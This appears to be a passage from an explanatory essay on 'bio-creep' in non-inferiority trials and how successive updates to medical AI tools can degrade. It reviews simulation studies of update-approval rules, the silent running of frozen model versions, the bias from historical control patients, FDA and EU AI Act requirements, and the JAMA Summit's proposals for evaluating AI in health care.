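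Statisticians call this gradual decline bio-creep. Everson-Stewart and Emerson simulated chains of 11 trials, each starting with a comparison of a drug with a placebo, followed by ten non-inferiority trials. When each drug's effect stayed the same over time, at most 6% of the chains led to the approval of an ineffective drug, and in many settings none did.

The results were worse when the drugs' effects changed. In one set of simulations, the drugs helped only some patients, and the share of such patients in the trials fell from 95% to 45% over the chain. Up to 16.3% of these chains approved an ineffective drug, and up to 4.9% approved a harmful one. Larger trials helped, but up to 10.2% of chains still approved an ineffective drug. Chains were also more likely to go wrong if the first trial had greatly overestimated the first drug's benefit.

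One setting in the study resembles software development, because each new drug tended to be a slightly worse version of the current standard. In that setting, an ineffective drug was approved in 23% of chains, even with the correct statistical method.

Evidence from real trials is more reassuring. Soonawala, Middelburg and colleagues combined 170 published trials in *Efficacy of experimental treatments compared with standard treatments in non-inferiority trials*. On average, the new treatments did as well as the standard ones, with a relative risk of 0.994 (a value above 1 would favour the standard treatment). Journals may be less likely to publish failures, but Beryl and Vach reduced this problem by starting from trial registers in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?* (2011). They found results for 63 of 74 completed trials, and the average effect slightly favoured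 the new treatments.

This good record seems to come mainly from companies testing reasonably good drugs, rather than from strict margins. Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins in 174 trials. They calculated that if 69% of the treatments entering such trials were truly worse than the standard, a treatment that passed a typical trial would have a 56% chance of being worse. If only half were worse, which fits the observed averages better, the chance would be about 36%.

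GAO looked for bio-creep among 18 drugs that the FDA had approved on the basis of non-inferiority trials and found no evidence of it. This offers limited reassurance, because GAO examined how the trials were designed and acknowledged that without a placebo group it is impossible to know whether bio-creep has occurred.

FDA officials described one custom that helps, telling GAO that later trials would most likely keep using the older comparison drug unless the newer one had proved superior. Similarly, in Everson-Stewart and Emerson's simulations, a new drug usually became the standard only if its estimated benefit was larger. Software companies, by contrast, often replace a version whether or not the new one is better, and then compare the next version with the replacement.

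Medical devices are a closer parallel to software than drugs are. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* describes trials of heart stents and valves that allowed the relative risk of a bad outcome to exceed 1.5. It warns of bio-creep if makers test each generation only against the one before. An average across all of medicine could easily hide a decline in one such field.

### Simulated updates of medical AI

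*Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) tested several rules for approving updates. The simulated models classified patients as sick or healthy, and an update passed if it improved either sensitivity or specificity without losing more than five percentage points on the other. In one simulation, each proposed update made one measure slightly worse and improved the other by half as much, and the measure that got worse alternated from one update to the next. In another, the proposals improved for a while and then went through cycles of decline and recovery.

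| Rule for approving an update | Final sensitivity, proposals slowly declining | Final sensitivity, proposals improving and then cycling |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 78.8% | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Compare with every earlier approved version | 77.8% | 79.9% |

Comparing each version only with the last allowed a slow decline. Sensitivity fell by seven points over about nine approved updates, and specificity fell by about as much. Comparing only with the first version was also unsafe, because once the models had become much better than the first one, they could lose most of that improvement and still pass. Only the rule that used every earlier version did well in both simulations.

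That rule delays good updates. When the developer simply retrained a model on more and more data, approving every update gave an average sensitivity of 92% over the whole period, compared with 82.5% under the strict rule. The final versions under the two policies were almost equally good.

The strict rule also failed when conditions changed so much that the ranking of the models kept changing. It ended with a sensitivity of 63%, while the untouched first version had 77%. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) likewise says that guarantees for such rules hold only if the data do not change over time. Feng and colleagues suggest that experts carry out a full review every couple of years and leave only the updates in between to an automatic rule.

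### What a frozen version can show

All of the better rules require somebody to keep the old versions in working order. Suppose the triage tool missed 100 of 2,000 urgent patients in its first year, and its sixth version misses 120 of 2,000 today. The tool may have got worse, or the patients may have become harder to assess. If the hospital still has the first version, it can check by running that version silently on this year's patients. The updates have helped if the first version would have missed 150 of the urgent patients, but have done harm if it would have missed only 100.

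This comparison costs little and puts no patient at risk, but it can't show whether either version is better than having no AI. Because the hospital acts on the sixth version's alerts, it also can't show which of them were unnecessary or whether the first version was wrong to stay silent, a limitation it shares with other shadow running.

Saving the model alone may not be enough. Paskov and colleagues list saved versions as one remedy for AI systems that change during a study, but note that safety filters and system settings can change too. A hospital would therefore need to save the whole system, including the software that prepares its data. Otherwise the old version might do badly only because its inputs have changed, as happened to the European weather centre's AI forecasts. The new version would then look better than it is.

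Companies sometimes have reasons not to make such comparisons easy. Feng and colleagues note that manufacturers have changed products partly because competitors find it hard to compare their own products with one that keeps changing.

### Do retired models remain available?

Many organisations now use general-purpose models that run on the developer's computers, so they can't preserve old versions themselves. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and the model can't run without them. The promise makes later comparisons possible, but it doesn't give outsiders a right to run the models.

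OpenAI and Google publish dates on which customers will lose access to older models. After such a date, an outside researcher generally can't repeat an earlier test, even if the company still has a copy of the model.

Models with public weights are much better reference versions, since anyone who has downloaded one can keep running it. A hospital that prefers a closed model could ask for a contract that guarantees access to the version it first tested. The developer would have to run the old version on computers that could run newer models, but a few days of access each year would be enough to rerun it on stored cases.

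### Borrowing control patients from earlier years

If no group without AI exists today, a hospital may be tempted to use patients from before the system arrived as the comparison. A similar choice arises in the "immortal" cancer trials that Heynemann and colleagues discuss, because some patients in the shared control group joined long before the newest treatment was added.

An invented trial shows the danger. The new treatment enters in the third year and has no effect, but care in general is improving.

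| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control group | 40 deaths among 400 | 36 among 400 | 32 among 400 |
| New treatment | – | – | 32 among 400 |

The treatment's death rate is 8%, the same as that of the third year's control patients, so comparing the two correctly shows no benefit. Comparing it with all 1,200 control patients, of whom 9% died, makes the treatment appear to reduce deaths by 11%. The bias is $w \times d$, where $w$ is the share of control patients from earlier years and $d$ is how much higher their death rate was than the third year's. Here that is two-thirds of 1.5 percentage points, or one point.

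Statisticians can correct for change over time if another treatment has been in the trial all along. They estimate the change from that treatment and the control group together, then remove it. The correction assumes that time affected all the groups alike.

If a hospital uses AI for everyone, all the control patients come from earlier years, so $w$ is 1 and nothing dilutes the bias. Even a small current holdout would help, because the hospital could check whether the held-out patients fare like those in the old records. The check would be rough, though. If 32 of 400 held-out patients died, the true death rate could be anywhere from about 5% to 11%.

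Drug researchers use old trials in a more limited way. *A victim of its own progress*, a paper on migraine drugs, recommends basing non-inferiority margins partly on the comparison drug's original placebo trials, not just on its result in a later trial against another drug. An AI developer could similarly base its margins on the last trial that had a group without AI. This would not show whether the original benefit still exists, but it would stop each new version from getting a new allowance to be worse than the one before.

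### What regulators require

Feng and colleagues wrote in response to a 2019 FDA proposal that would let a manufacturer describe changes to its software in advance and then make them without a new application. In December 2022, Congress gave the FDA the power to approve such plans, and the FDA issued final guidance two years later. Manufacturers have to say what they will change, how they will test the changes and what could go wrong.

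The American rules offer some protection against drift. The guidance recommends comparing the changed device with the device before any changes. When a manufacturer seeks clearance for another device by comparing it with one that has a plan for changes, the law also requires the comparison to use the version from before those changes. But most medical AI reaches the American market because it is "substantially equivalent" to an older device, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with a still older one. A chain of comparisons can therefore form between products even if each product's own updates are compared with a fixed version.

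The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies that sell high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on the systems' performance for as long as they are in use. If a system keeps learning, the company must also limit feedback loops, in which the system's output distorts its later input. Such loops are the problem behind naive updating. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027 for some high-risk systems and August 2028 for others.

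Neither set of rules requires a continuing comparison with care that uses no AI. The FDA has required such a comparison before sale for some software that helps doctors read scans, usually in a study where doctors read the same stored images with and without the software. Once a product is on sale, both regulatory systems mainly check whether it still performs as its maker claimed. A product can pass that check while patients do no better than they would without it, and a prediction model that harms patients can still appear accurate.

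### The JAMA Summit's proposals

Even these rules don't cover many tools. *AI, Health, and Health Care Today and Tomorrow* (Angus, Khera and colleagues, October 2025) reports the conclusions of a meeting convened by the medical journal *JAMA*. It says the health effects of AI tools often go unmeasured, partly because evaluation is difficult and partly because nobody requires it. For example, software that schedules operating rooms could change how quickly patients get urgent surgery, but a hospital can adopt it without any evaluation or regulatory review.

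Angus and colleagues also point out that most existing standards for responsible AI cover safety monitoring, such as catching invented facts, or whether an institution has followed the right procedures. They do not cover whether patients' health improves. A tool's effect on health can differ between hospitals because it depends heavily on how staff see its output, how they were trained and where they work.

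The report makes four proposals:

- Developers, regulators, health systems and the people who use the tools should work together from a tool's design through to its evaluation in use.
- Researchers should develop methods that let health systems measure a tool's effectiveness quickly and reliably.
- The United States should build a nationally representative data system for learning how tools affect health in different settings.
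- Governments and markets should give organisations a reason to do this work.

Incentives may matter most, since each hospital would rather have another do the testing. Insurers could change this by paying hospitals more for a tool while they are taking part in a trial of it.

A national data system would be most useful while hospitals still differ in which tools they use, as American clinics once did with mammography software. If every hospital used the same triage tool, the system would have data on current patients treated without that tool only from randomised rollouts or holdouts.
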